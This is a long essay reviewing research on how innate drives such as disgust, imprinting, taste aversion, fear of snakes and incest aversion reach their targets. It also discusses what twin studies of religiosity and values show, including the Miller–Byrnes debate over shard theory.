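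In *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 36 Chinese students judged the same six acts three times, each time next to an open bottle that smelled of fish, strawberries or nothing. Three acts caused harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, and three were impure, such as drinking urine. If disgust is specially connected with purity, the fishy smell should have affected judgments of the impure acts most. Instead, the students judged the harmful acts more harshly with the fish than with the strawberries, and their judgments of the impure acts didn't change. Among 93 children aged three to six, only the four- to five-year-olds showed any effect, and the smell made both kinds of act seem worse to them. The samples were small, so neither pattern means much until someone repeats it.

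These failures weaken the claim that any passing disgust makes people stricter, but they matter less to Rozin and Haidt's main idea. A woman could be revolted by sacrilege because her upbringing attached disgust to it, and still judge a thief no more harshly after a bitter drink. Byrnes's theory predicts this, because her attention should go to the drink rather than the thief. To test whether disgust has attached to sacrilege, researchers need to look at what people feel when they think about sacrilege.

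### When "disgusting" means "infuriating"

Asking people what disgusts them can mislead, because the word "disgusted" can also describe anger. In a 2002 study by Robin Nabi, Americans who described a time they had felt "disgusted" often told stories that sounded like anger. "Grossed out" came closer to what psychologists mean by disgust. Korean speakers don't use their nearest equivalent of "disgust" for moral violations, so the English word may make disgust seem to have spread further from food to morals than it has.

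Aznar, in *Do children feel moral disgust?*, reports that mothers and children mostly connect disgust with physical things and anger with moral wrongs. Aznar concludes that children as old as eight use "disgust" for moral wrongs only as a metaphor, if at all. This counts against the view that moral disgust is innate, but is compatible with the view that cultures teach it. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) takes the second view, and says that the connection between disgust and moral violations could be learned, as morality itself largely seems to be.

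Researchers can also study disgust through facial expressions, without relying on the words people use. In 2009 Hanah Chapman and colleagues recorded activity in the muscle that raises the upper lip. It contracted when people tasted something bitter, when they looked at pictures of filth, and when another player in a game made them an unfair offer. This is some of the best evidence that moral disgust is more than a figure of speech. Critics replied that people can also make a disgusted face to show disapproval, much as they might hold their noses at a bad idea, so the muscle's contraction doesn't prove that they feel sick.

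Landy and Piazza's *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* describes a narrower view, held by several researchers, that moral offences disgust people only when they involve something that would be disgusting anyway, such as gore or certain sexual acts. On this view, a murderer who eats his victim disgusts people because he eats human flesh, while an accountant who empties a pension fund only makes them furious. This fits most of the evidence well, but it explains disgust at a dictator's clean sweater less well, because the sweater has no gore on it.

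### Which parts are fixed?

The parts of disgust most likely to be innate are reactions and ways of learning. Newborns already grimace at bitter tastes, and nobody has to be taught to feel nauseous. People are probably also biased towards learning disgust at animal products and bodily waste, and towards treating contact as contamination. Genes could produce all of this without specifying the concept of faeces or of a hyena.

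Faeces are the closest thing to a universal target of disgust. Nearly all healthy adults are averse to them, though babies are not. Disgust at the smell of decay is less universal, since many people have eaten putrid meat with pleasure. Disgust at pork or horse meat varies between societies, and where someone grew up predicts it quite well. But neither the drive nor the danger of disease explains why one society came to find pigs disgusting and another horses.

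People probably feel real disgust when someone breaks a purity rule about bodies, food or sex, including the widespread taboo on incest. Anger better explains their reactions to fraud, betrayal and unfairness, unless new evidence shows otherwise. Researchers could test this by asking people what they would do, without using the word "disgusting". Anger makes people want to confront or punish a cheat. If they would also refuse to drink from his cup after it had been washed, and would still refuse after he had repaid the money, disgust would be a much more likely explanation.

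## Which drives reach nearly the same target in almost everyone?

Nearly every chick hatched in a farmyard ends up following a hen, and most adults are repelled by the thought of sex with a brother or sister. Chicks and people both have to learn these targets, yet the targets vary far less between individuals than the things people seek status through.

A common explanation is prepared learning, an innate bias that makes some associations much easier to learn than others. Researchers have looked for it in chicks that attach to their mothers, rats that fall ill after eating, monkeys that watch other monkeys panic, and children who grow up with siblings. Each kind of learning sometimes goes wrong, and the mistakes show which cues the learner relies on.

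### What a chick takes for its mother

A chick becomes attached to a hen through a process biologists call filial imprinting. Douglas Spalding described it in the nineteenth century, and Konrad Lorenz later made it famous. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, a chick can form a preference for a conspicuous object after seeing it for only fifteen minutes. Chicks in laboratories have become attached to plastic cylinders and computer screens.

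Even if a chick could easily become attached to a bucket, farmyard chicks seldom do, because certain things attract them from the start. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports experiments in which researchers kept chicks in darkness, then showed them animations made of moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a living animal, including those that moved like a cat, a potential predator, as well as those that moved like a hen.

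Chicks are also drawn to a bird's head. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes how researchers took apart a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor, and showed chicks the parts in various positions. The head and neck mattered most, and later experiments narrowed this down to the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* adds that chicks are drawn to red, which is prominent on a hen's head, and to things that start moving without being pushed. Other things have some of these features, but in a chick's first days a hen is usually the only thing nearby that has them all.

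The innate preference and the learned one seem to depend on different parts of the brain. When researchers destroyed one region of the forebrain, chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, but those that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl kept some of theirs, presumably because they were still attracted to its head. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained some chicks with a rotating stuffed fowl and others with a rotating red box that lit up. The chicks approached the fowl more, but the box led to more activity of *c-fos*, a gene associated with changes in the brain during learning. Perhaps a chick has more to learn about a box because so little of it matches the innate preference.

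The innate preference makes some objects more attractive than others, but a chick can still become attached to a plastic cylinder. *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* places the sensitive period in the first days of life and describes the resulting attachment as irreversible. This works well in a farmyard because a hen is nearly always there during this period, but a chick in a laboratory can become attached to a box.

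### Why illness spoils a flavour

The psychologist Martin Seligman once ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and fell ill that night. The cause was probably flu, but even after he realised this, he couldn't stand the sight or taste of the sauce. *Classical Conditioning*, which retells the story, asks why he came to dislike the sauce and not the steak, the restaurant or the other guests.

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment on this kind of learning. They gave rats sweet water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. They punished some of the rats with electric shocks and made others ill, for instance with X-rays. Then they tested the rats' reactions to the taste separately from their reactions to the light and noise.

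| | Sweet taste | Light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| After illness | Rats avoided it | Rats didn't avoid them |
| After shock | Rats didn't avoid it | Rats avoided them |

The rats learned about the taste when they fell ill and about the light and noise when they got a shock. The light and noise can't simply have been harder to notice than the taste, because the rats would then have learned less about them from either punishment.

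Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, and some reviewers thought it had too many treatments, others too few. Garcia's group then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid a certain size of pellet, and illness made them avoid a certain taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the original experiment lacked important controls, but describes later research that dealt with the problem.

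A bias towards tastes is particularly useful because food poisoning takes time to cause illness. Rats can learn to avoid a flavour even if they fall ill four to six hours after tasting it. By then a rat has seen and heard many other things, and without some bias it could associate the illness with any of them. The delay is also a problem for Byrnes's general account, in which a thought assessor learns mainly about whatever the animal was thinking of just before the reaction. To explain taste aversion, he would need to add something like a lasting memory of recent flavours that illness can reactivate.

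The bias can still create an aversion to the wrong flavour, as it did with Seligman's sauce. It can also fail to protect an animal from the real danger. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early research by Rzóska, who found that rats that survived a poisoned bait refused to eat it again. But they readily ate the same poison in a new food, because they had learned to avoid the food rather than the poison.

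We can predict that illness will tend to put an animal off a flavour, but to predict which flavour, we need to know what the animal ate. Two people with the same innate bias may dislike different foods because one ate béarnaise sauce before catching flu and the other ate prawns.

### Toy snakes and silk flowers

Many people are afraid of snakes, spiders and heights, but few are afraid of hammers or electrical outlets, which are probably at least as likely to hurt them. In 1971 Seligman suggested that people are predisposed to learn fears of things that threatened their early ancestors. This is hard to test in adults because they have all heard that snakes are dangerous. In experiments by Arne Öhman and colleagues, people who got shocks while looking at pictures of snakes or spiders kept sweating at those pictures for longer than people who got shocks while looking at flowers or mushrooms.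 But some attempts to repeat this result failed, and sweating may not mean that someone is afraid.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and had never seen a snake or a flower. Such monkeys usually aren't afraid of snakes at first, but they can learn the fear from others. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an earlier experiment in which five of six monkeys became afraid after watching their parents react to snakes.

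Cook and Mineka filmed two frightened monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. They edited the films so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting to either a small toy snake or silk flowers. The monkeys' behaviour was the same in both versions. Twenty-two other monkeys watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after these sessions, the researchers put toy snakes or silk flowers in an open box and measured how long each monkey took to reach over them for food.

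At first, both groups reached for the food quickly. After the films, the monkeys in the snake group took significantly longer and showed more signs of fear, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. The flower group reached as quickly as before.

The researchers got a similar result with 20 monkeys, a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time every monkey saw both toys on film, one with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm one. Those that saw a monkey frightened of the crocodile became afraid of it, but those that saw a monkey frightened of the rabbit didn't become afraid of either toy. So seeing a crocodile and a frightened monkey in the same film wasn't enough to make the monkeys fear the crocodile unless the filmed monkey seemed afraid of it.

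In a related experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when filmed flowers signalled a reward as when toy snakes did. The bias therefore seems to affect how easily monkeys learn to fear snakes, rather than how easily they learn about snakes in general or how much attention they pay to flowers.

Nobody knows exactly what the monkeys recognise. The toys weren't slimy and didn't slither, so a dislike of slime or sudden movement can't easily explain the results. Cook and Mineka didn't conclude that monkeys are born with a complete picture of a snake. They had little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, so the crocodile may have frightened the monkeys because it looks like a snake. They suggested testing other reptiles that never hunted monkeys, such as turtles.

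The trigger, in the sense used here, was another monkey's fear rather than the toy snakes, since the monkeys weren't afraid of the toys before the films. The look of a toy affected whether the monkeys could learn to fear it. In Byrnes's spider example, a crude detector in the brainstem sets off fear directly. The monkey results suggest that some innate detectors may instead only make it easier to learn to fear an object.

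This kind of learning can also produce mistaken fears, since the monkeys became afraid of harmless rubber toys. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around a snake. When they later saw a frightened monkey, they learned less fear or none. So a monkey's early companions can determine whether it becomes afraid of snakes, but they may not be able to teach it to fear flowers.

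### How do children recognise a sibling?

In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. Natural selection could favour this aversion because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. But people can't see one another's genes, so they would need some other sign of who their siblings are.

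Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that people use two main cues to recognize siblings. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which is good evidence that the baby is your brother or sister. Younger siblings weren't alive to see this for older ones, so they have to rely on the second cue, which is how long they lived with another child while the parents were looking after them. On this theory, the brain combines the cues into an estimate of how closely related someone is, which affects both how much you want to help them and how disgusting you find the thought of sex with them.

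They argue that these cues must be innate because a child who had to learn which signs indicate kinship would already need to know who its relatives were. This argument isn't conclusive, since parents tell children who their siblings are. But in the researchers' surveys of more than 600 people, how long siblings had lived together predicted their feelings better than their beliefs about whether they were related. It also predicted feelings towards step-siblings and adoptive siblings.

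Younger siblings who had lived longer with an older sibling helped that sibling more, felt more disgust at the thought of sex with them, and judged incest between other siblings more harshly. Older siblings who had seen their mother care for the younger one as a baby felt strongly inclined to help that sibling and strongly disgusted at the thought of sex with them, regardless of how long the two had lived together.

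The older siblings' answers also allow us to compare the two cues. Across 128 pairs of siblings, having seen their mother care for the baby had a correlation of 0.32 with how much they helped the younger sibling, while years of living together had a correlation of 0.24. The cues often occur together, with a correlation of 0.66. If only the mother cue mattered, years together would still have a correlation with helping of about

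0.32 × 0.66 ≈ 0.21

This is close to the actual correlation of 0.24, so the years seem to add little once someone has seen the mother with the baby. If only the years mattered, the mother cue's correlation should be about 0.16 (0.24 × 0.66), half the actual 0.32. But a correlation of 0.32 means the mother cue accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in helping.

The sexual side of the theory has weaker support. Children who live together for longer may disapprove of incest more because they come from more stable or traditional families, which teach them to disapprove. Lieberman and colleagues reject this explanation because disapproval increased with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex but not one of the same sex. However, the same-sex result came from only 30 people. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* also used a small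 sample and found nearly the reverse, with disgust and moral judgment depending on years with a same-sex sibling but not an opposite-sex one. The findings on helping have held up better. Studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina supported both cues and found that seeing one's father care for the baby made no difference.

### When unrelated children grow up together

If children recognise siblings by these cues, they should sometimes treat an unrelated child as a sibling. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf tested this in northern Taiwan, where some families adopted a young girl, brought her up as a daughter and later married her to their son. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, summarise his comparison of these marriages with arranged marriages in which the couple first met on their wedding day, covering more than 14,000 marriages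 in all. Couples who had grown up together were 2.5 times as likely to divorce, and those who met on their wedding day had 25 percent more children. Wolf (1970), in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, reports that wives who had grown up with their husbands were also more likely to avoid them in favour of other men.

Marriages also tended to produce fewer children and end in divorce more often the younger the girl was when the family adopted her, especially if she was under three. Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village, where men often married a cousin they had grown up with. Marriages to a father's brother's daughter produced 23 percent fewer children than other marriages and were four times as likely to end in divorce.

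Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, reviews other explanations for the Taiwanese results. One is that some families treated their adopted daughters harshly, and another is that people looked down on these marriages. The effect of age at adoption makes low status less convincing, since a girl adopted at eight entered the same kind of marriage as one adopted at one. Harsh treatment could still explain the age effect, because a girl who arrived earlier had more years to resent the family. According to another critic, the couples grew up as brother and sister and learned only around the time of the marriage that they would be husband and wife. If so, they may have been reluctant because of what they had been taught about incest.

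These marriages still produced more than four children on average, so Shor and Simchai argue that growing up together at most reduces attraction and doesn't create an aversion. That may be right, though a couple whose relatives expect grandchildren might have several children without much desire for each other.

The other famous evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim. Until the 1980s, most of these communal settlements raised children in groups of about the same age. The children slept in a separate house and saw their parents for only two to four hours each afternoon. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way. Only 14, or 0.5 percent, were between members of the same group, although he calculated that about 4 percent would be expected in small groups. None of these 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. In his abstract,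 which PsychTable reproduces, Shepher reports no marriages within a group, perhaps because he left these couples out.

John Hartung later reanalysed the data and found about as many marriages as one would expect, given how many other partners were available. Most people from kibbutzim also served in the army before marrying and met many potential partners there. In any case, people can be attracted to classmates without marrying them.

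Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim about their feelings toward the group they had grown up with. A third had felt strongly attracted to at least one member, and another fifth moderately attracted. Most of the others had felt indifferent, and only two women described any aversion. Twenty-four of the 32 men had felt attracted to someone in their group, compared with 8 of the 28 women. The women often said that boys their age were immature. Only three interviewees had had consensual intercourse with someone from their group. Many said that relationships within the group would have caused trouble or that adults disapproved of them. One woman heard people compare her relationship with a classmate to incest.

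Critics objected that many of the younger interviewees had less communal childhoods than earlier generations. Shor and Simchai (2012) replied that everyone in their sample had spent at least their first six years in the full communal system.

It is more of a problem that they counted people as attracted if they had felt drawn to even one member of the group. The interviewees had an average of 6.4 peers of the opposite sex. Suppose the chance of being attracted to any one of them was 11 percent, independently of the others. The chance of being attracted to at least one would then be

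1 − 0.89^6.4 ≈ 0.53

This matches the 53 percent that Shor and Simchai found. So their result is good evidence against a strong aversion to everyone in the group, but growing up together could still have reduced attraction considerably. To test that, they would have needed to ask the same people about their attraction to others they knew equally well but hadn't grown up with.

Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel asked 49 people from kibbutzim about each peer separately. In Shor's account, their results were mixed. Men who had lived with a woman longer found her less attractive, while women who had lived with a man longer found him more attractive. Participants also rated sex between siblings as far more wrong than sex between kibbutz classmates.

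This difference is hard to explain with Westermarck's hypothesis, because kibbutz children spent much more time with their classmates than with their siblings. The mother cue might explain it, since children saw a caregiver, not their own mother, look after their classmates. Shor doubts this because siblings also lived in separate children's houses and would seldom have seen their mother with a younger sibling. But they visited their parents every afternoon, and nobody knows how much contact the cue requires. The ordinary incest taboo probably explains at least part of the difference.

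If Lieberman and colleagues are right, the feelings between unrelated children who grow up together are a predictable error. Throughout most of human evolution, a child who lived in your home for years, or whom your mother nursed, was very likely your sibling. A mechanism that relies on those cues should respond to an adopted child in much the same way, and more strongly when both cues are present. Kibbutz classmates have only the years together. In Taiwan, a boy whose mother adopted a newborn girl would have had both cues, while the girl had only the years with him, so he should have felt more reluctant than she did. Wolf concluded that growing up together affects men and women equally, which seems to count against this prediction. But it's hard to tell from the number of children a couple has which of them was reluctant, so it would have been better to ask them.

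On this theory, the opposite error is also possible. Siblings who grow up apart have neither cue, so they shouldn't develop the usual aversion, even if they learn as adults that they are related. Some siblings who grow up together also have sexual contact. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* reports that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do, and that researchers still know little about why. Such cases show that the aversion, whatever its source, doesn't protect every child.

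### What makes a target narrow?

The chick, the rat and the monkey all learn about something their senses can pick out, such as a hen, a flavour or the shape of a snake. They can learn from very little experience. A chick may need only fifteen minutes, and one bad meal can put an animal off a food. In Cook and Mineka's second experiment, the monkeys grew no more afraid after the first four sessions. In the places where these animals evolved, the cue usually led them to the right thing.

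Fast learning makes a target predictable only when the right object is present much more reliably than its rivals while the animal is learning. It works for the chick because its first companion is nearly always a hen. But someone who catches flu after dinner can be put off a sauce for years by a single coincidence.

Sibling aversion supports this, because it seems to develop slowly. Shepher thought the first six years were decisive, while Wolf favoured the first three. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that 12 of Shepher's 14 couples had joined the same group only after age three, so his data would fit Wolf's limit equally well. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years siblings lived together predicted their feelings better than the age at which they began living together. Even if learning takes most of childhood, the aversion will usually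 attach to the right people, because most siblings see each other nearly every day.

An innate mechanism could help a child identify a sibling without his understanding what a sibling is, even though siblings have no particular look or smell. He would only need to recognise his mother, notice that she is caring for a baby, and keep track of that baby as it grows. He has to learn who his mother is first, so one learned target helps him find another. If this is how it works, a drive can reach a fairly abstract target without being wired directly to the concept, provided that each step depends on something the child can see or hear.

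Incest taboos make it hard to tell how much of the aversion comes from this mechanism. A child in an ordinary family gets the cues and also learns that sex between siblings is wrong, so nearly everyone could end up with the same aversion even if the innate part were weak. The desire for esteem has much less to guide it towards one target. People can show approval of a child for almost anything, from football to prayer, and no known innate bias makes one of these much easier to learn than another.

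## Why do people raised in the same culture end up with different targets?

Siblings can grow up in the same house, go to the same church and win praise for the same things, yet one becomes a deacon and the other stops going to church after leaving home. Genes may be part of the reason, because siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people. They also have different friends, teachers and luck. Researchers study twins to estimate how much genes, family and everything else contribute.

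### How twin studies divide up the differences

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

The standard method divides the differences between people in some trait into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genetic differences, which is the trait's heritability. C is the share that goes with the family environment, meaning whatever makes children from one household alike, including their parents, neighbourhood and church. E is everything else, such as events that happen to only one twin, and also errors of measurement. If these influences simply add up, then

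correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A, so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. C is the identical twins' correlation minus A, and E is 1 minus the identical twins' correlation.

Bradshaw and Ellison (2008), in *Do Genetic Factors Influence Religious Life?*, applied this method to adult American twins who had answered a national survey in the mid-1990s. The correlation in how often twins went to religious services was 0.53 among 305 identical pairs and 0.37 among 266 same-sex fraternal pairs. So A is 2 × (0.53 − 0.37) = 0.32, C is 0.53 − 0.32 = 0.21, and E is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. They also fitted a more elaborate statistical model and got the same three figures.

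### How religious, and which religion?

| Difference between people | Genes | Shared family | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they attend services | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| How much religion matters to them | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Whether they take the Bible literally | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Whether they think one should stick to one faith | 41% | 4% | 55% |
| Whether they have been "born again" | 65% | 6% | 29% |
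| Whether they belong to a conservative denomination | 12% | 51% | 37% |

The last row comes from a 1997 study of American women by Kenneth Kendler and colleagues, which Bradshaw and Ellison cite. Among the same women, genes accounted for about 30 percent of the differences in personal devotion and shared family for about 20 percent. So families seem to have influenced which kind of church the women belonged to more than how devout they were. The study was too small to be sure of this, since identical twins weren't significantly more alike than fraternal twins on either measure.

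Larger studies agree about affiliation, though. Eaves, Martin and Heath, in *Religious affiliation in twins and their parents* (1990), analysed 3,810 pairs of Australian twins and concluded that people mostly inherit their religion culturally, more from mothers than from fathers. They found a moderate genetic effect only in female twins who no longer lived together. D'Onofrio, Eaves and colleagues (1999) reached a similar conclusion about affiliation in a very large American sample of twins and their relatives.

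Politics shows the same pattern. Byrnes, in *Heritability* (2025), cites a 2012 study by Hatemi and McDermott in which the family people grew up in strongly influenced which party they identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. Byrnes suggests that people pick up a "default" party or religion from the community they grow up in, and many never change it. Parties and religions are broad enough to suit many kinds of people, so a Catholic who loves ritual and another who mainly runs the food bank can stay in the same church.

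Genes seem to influence a drive's target as well as its strength, so the target doesn't depend on family alone. For example, genes explain more of the variation in whether people take the Bible literally, a fairly specific belief, than in how often they attend services. Earlier studies put the genetic share at 20 to 45 percent for a range of conservative religious attitudes, including views on the Sabbath and on the authority of the church, though Kendler and colleagues found almost no genetic influence on personal religious conservatism. Niels Waller and colleagues also found a genetic influence on people's interest in religious occupations.

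The most striking result is for being born again, which a little over half of the twins said they had experienced. The correlations that Bradshaw and Ellison report imply that about one identical pair in seven gave different answers, compared with about three in ten fraternal pairs. Two unrelated people would differ about half the time. But hardly anyone is born again where people have never heard of Jesus. The twins all lived in a country where evangelical Christianity was easy to find, so the 65 percent describes differences in who took it up there.

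The influence of genes on religion also seems to grow with age. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes a study by Laura Koenig and colleagues of 273 pairs of male twins with an average age of 33. Genes accounted for 12 percent of the differences in how religious the men remembered being as children and 44 percent of the differences in how religious they were as adults. The share due to family environment fell from about half to about a fifth. Other researchers who followed American twins as they grew up saw a similar shift.

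Genetic influence on religion doesn't show up in every population. Among Australians over 50, Katherine Kirk and colleagues found no genetic influence on churchgoing, while shared family accounted for about 60 percent of the differences. A survey of Danish twins aged 20 to 40, only about 6 percent of whom went to church monthly, also points to upbringing, because fraternal twins were nearly as alike as identical twins on most questions about religion.

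### What heritability can't show

These results differ partly because heritability describes a particular population. Byrnes gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes build arms, but nearly all the variation comes from accidents, so the heritability is low. Native language has a heritability of about zero worldwide, because children learn whatever language the adults around them speak, regardless of their genes. Something that everyone in a population shares can't explain the differences between them, however much it matters. If every American family praised football equally, C for football would be zero, even if American children loved football only because adults praised it.

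Heritability also doesn't show how genes have their effect. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society where red-haired children are despised, neglected by their families and discriminated against at school. These children would probably score lower on intelligence tests, and a twin study would correctly find that genes influenced the scores. But the genes would change only hair colour, and the mistreatment would lower the scores. In the same way, genes that make a boy tall could make him love basketball, because tall boys get more admiration for playing it.

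The arithmetic also depends on assumptions that may not hold:

- Religious people tend to marry each other. If that makes husbands and wives more alike genetically, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. Suppose they share 60 percent. The genetic share for attending services would then be 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.40 instead of 0.32, and the family share would fall from 0.21 to 0.13.
- Some genes may matter only in combination. Fraternal twins share half of their varying genes but only a quarter of the pairs of them, so combinations make them much less alike than identical twins. The formula then overstates the additive effect of genes and understates the effect of family, sometimes giving a C below zero.
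- Parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones because they know the twins are identical. Researchers have checked this with parents who were wrong about which kind of twins they had, and the assumption held up reasonably well.

Bradshaw and Ellison asked the twins how important religion had been in their home when they were growing up, and estimated that genes accounted for 19 percent of the differences in the answers. Both twins in a pair were describing the same home, so if identical twins agree about it more than fraternal twins do, genes must be affecting how people remember or judge their childhoods, or how they answer questionnaires. Genes could affect some of the twins' other answers in the same way.

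Studies that measure DNA directly usually give lower heritability estimates than twin studies. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* compares estimates for behavioural problems of 58 percent from twins and 6 percent from DNA. The gap is smaller for height, at 70 to 80 percent from twins and 45 percent from DNA. Byrnes thinks most of the gap for personality comes from combinations of genes, which the usual DNA studies miss because they add up the effects of single genes. Behaviour geneticists haven't settled the matter.

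The remaining share, E, is often the largest and the hardest to interpret. Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed attempts to measure differences within families, such as different friends, different teachers and parents with favourites, and found that the measured differences explained almost nothing. E could be partly measurement error, partly biological noise and partly luck, such as one twin happening to meet a friend who loves sailing.

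In *Beyond Heritability*, Johnson, Turkheimer and colleagues considered the basic finding so well established that they saw little need for more studies of the heritability of single traits. That seems right for this question too, because estimating the heritability of another attitude wouldn't tell us how people come to hold it.

### Do heritable values refute learned values?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks the evidence from twins counts against a family of theories about how values form. In 2022 he criticised Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, in which people's values are learned tendencies that grow out of fairly crude innate rewards and are each active in certain situations. Miller called this a relatively "blank slate" view and made three main objections.

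Almost any value that differs between people and that researchers can measure reliably is heritable, while family environment usually has little effect. A 2015 review of 17,804 human traits found an average heritability of 0.49.

Miller also argues that the theory predicts the wrong trend with age. If genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, he would expect genetic influence to shrink as people gained experience, but it often grows. For example, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

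Genetic differences affect the wiring of the whole cortex. Miller takes this as evidence against the idea that the cortex starts out blank and genes supply only simple reward circuits deeper in the brain.

Byrnes accepts the evidence from twins but thinks it fits a learning theory well. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he proposes that genes make people differ in their reward functions, meaning how innately rewarding or aversive they find various situations. Two people may both like admiration, novelty and quiet, but in different proportions. Over the years each tries many ways of living and keeps the ones that feel good. People with similar reward functions will tend to end up with similar lives, so learned values will be heritable.

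On this account, heritability should rise with age, because people need time to find what suits them. In Byrnes's example, Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears any during her sheltered childhood, so she won't be an authoritarian child. By forty, she has met many people and read many things, so she has had plenty of chances to encounter those ideas and adopt them. Some innate rewards also change as the body matures, as the sex drive does at puberty, so a desire that appears late can also be partly innate.

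Byrnes agrees that genes determine the cortex's large-scale layout and so make some patterns easier to learn in some places than in others. But an artificial network also has a wiring plan before training, and all its knowledge still comes from training.

Byrnes adds that nobody could have a separate gene for each thing they like. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani, and guesses that he likes some 5,000 other things. Genes for taste buds presumably help explain why he likes the chocolate. Genes that affect his sense of beauty presumably help explain why he likes the river, and so would an experience such as a first kiss on the riverbank.

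Byrnes has the stronger argument here. The heritability of values doesn't show that genes specify them, and Turner's argument about the genome, if it works, concerns how genes can influence values rather than how much. But on this defence, a moderate heritability gives shard theory little support, because the theory fits any moderate figure. Its developers replied to Miller that they would have guessed about 50 percent and that the theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

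Byrnes's explanation is also incomplete. He doesn't know what sort of innate reward would make someone like Alice warm to authoritarian ideas, and calls this an important open question. Some genetic influences could be quite indirect. A reader of his essay pointed out that a person with genes for a small, weak body has more to fear from aggressive people and dangerous sports, and may learn to be anxious even if her innate fear is no stronger than anyone else's.

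### Are there genes for liking hybrid cars?

Some critics think that finding heritability almost everywhere discredits twin studies. Researchers have reported genetic influences on credit card debt, voting, time spent texting (in a study by Miller and others), and preferences for particular soups and snacks, hybrid cars, science fiction films and jazz. Natural selection can't have given anyone a gene for preferring hybrid cars. One critic asks whether behaviour geneticists would question their method even if it implied that speaking Chinese, being an Anglican or shopping at Macy's was heritable.

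A taste can be heritable without having a gene of its own, so the objection is mistaken if it assumes otherwise. Somebody who is curious about machines, worries about the future and has a good income may be more likely to want a hybrid car. If genes affect any of those things, the taste will be somewhat heritable. It would have been less heritable in 1950, when nobody could buy a hybrid. Twin studies also don't find large genetic effects for everything. Eaves, Martin and Heath found that religious affiliation, such as being an Anglican, is mostly cultural.

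The critic's stronger point is that twin studies of conservatism may not have found what researchers think they have. Type 1 diabetes has much the same symptoms everywhere, so we can define it without mentioning a country or a century, even though it is about 45 times as common in Finland as in Venezuela. We can't define conservatism this way, because American conservatives today hold very different views from German conservatives of the eighteenth century, and historians can't find a set of attitudes common to all conservatives. A twin study that reports conservatism is heritable has measured agreement with a list of opinions that go together in one country at one time. The genes involved might incline people towards order, caution or loyalty to their group, and those inclinations could attach to quite different opinions somewhere else.

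On this reading, the odd findings support the distinction between drives and targets. To identify the drive, a researcher would have to look at what the same genes are associated with in several cultures. If the genes associated with biblical literalism in Tennessee were also associated with strict Marxism in the Soviet Union, that would be a good reason to think both satisfy the same wish for certainty.

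### Does learning continue or get stuck?

Byrnes's reply to Miller depends on people continuing to learn what they want. If everyone settled on their targets for good by age ten, parents and neighbours would have a large and lasting influence, and adults wouldn't have time to find what suits them.

Byrnes thinks parents have less control over even a small child than they seem to. They can't see what the child is thinking. A boy who enjoys defying his parents may get a little reward from each defiant thought, which Byrnes imagines happening 3,000 times a day. Praise from his parents comes a few times a day, sometimes rewards the wrong thing, and may not even please him. So he learns whatever feels best to him when his parents are around, which isn't always what they want him to learn.

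After childhood, people move house, change jobs, fall in love and make new friends. Byrnes calls this "shaking the jar". Each change makes people try new ways of living, at least briefly, and they tend to keep the ones they like. A boy who learned to love football before anyone praised him for piety may later get praise for piety alone, which is what he needed for the gap between football and piety to close. Byrnes points out that parenting affects people less once they grow up, and that many people behave quite differently with their parents and their friends. He also notes that adults took to mobile phones and changed their minds about gay marriage.

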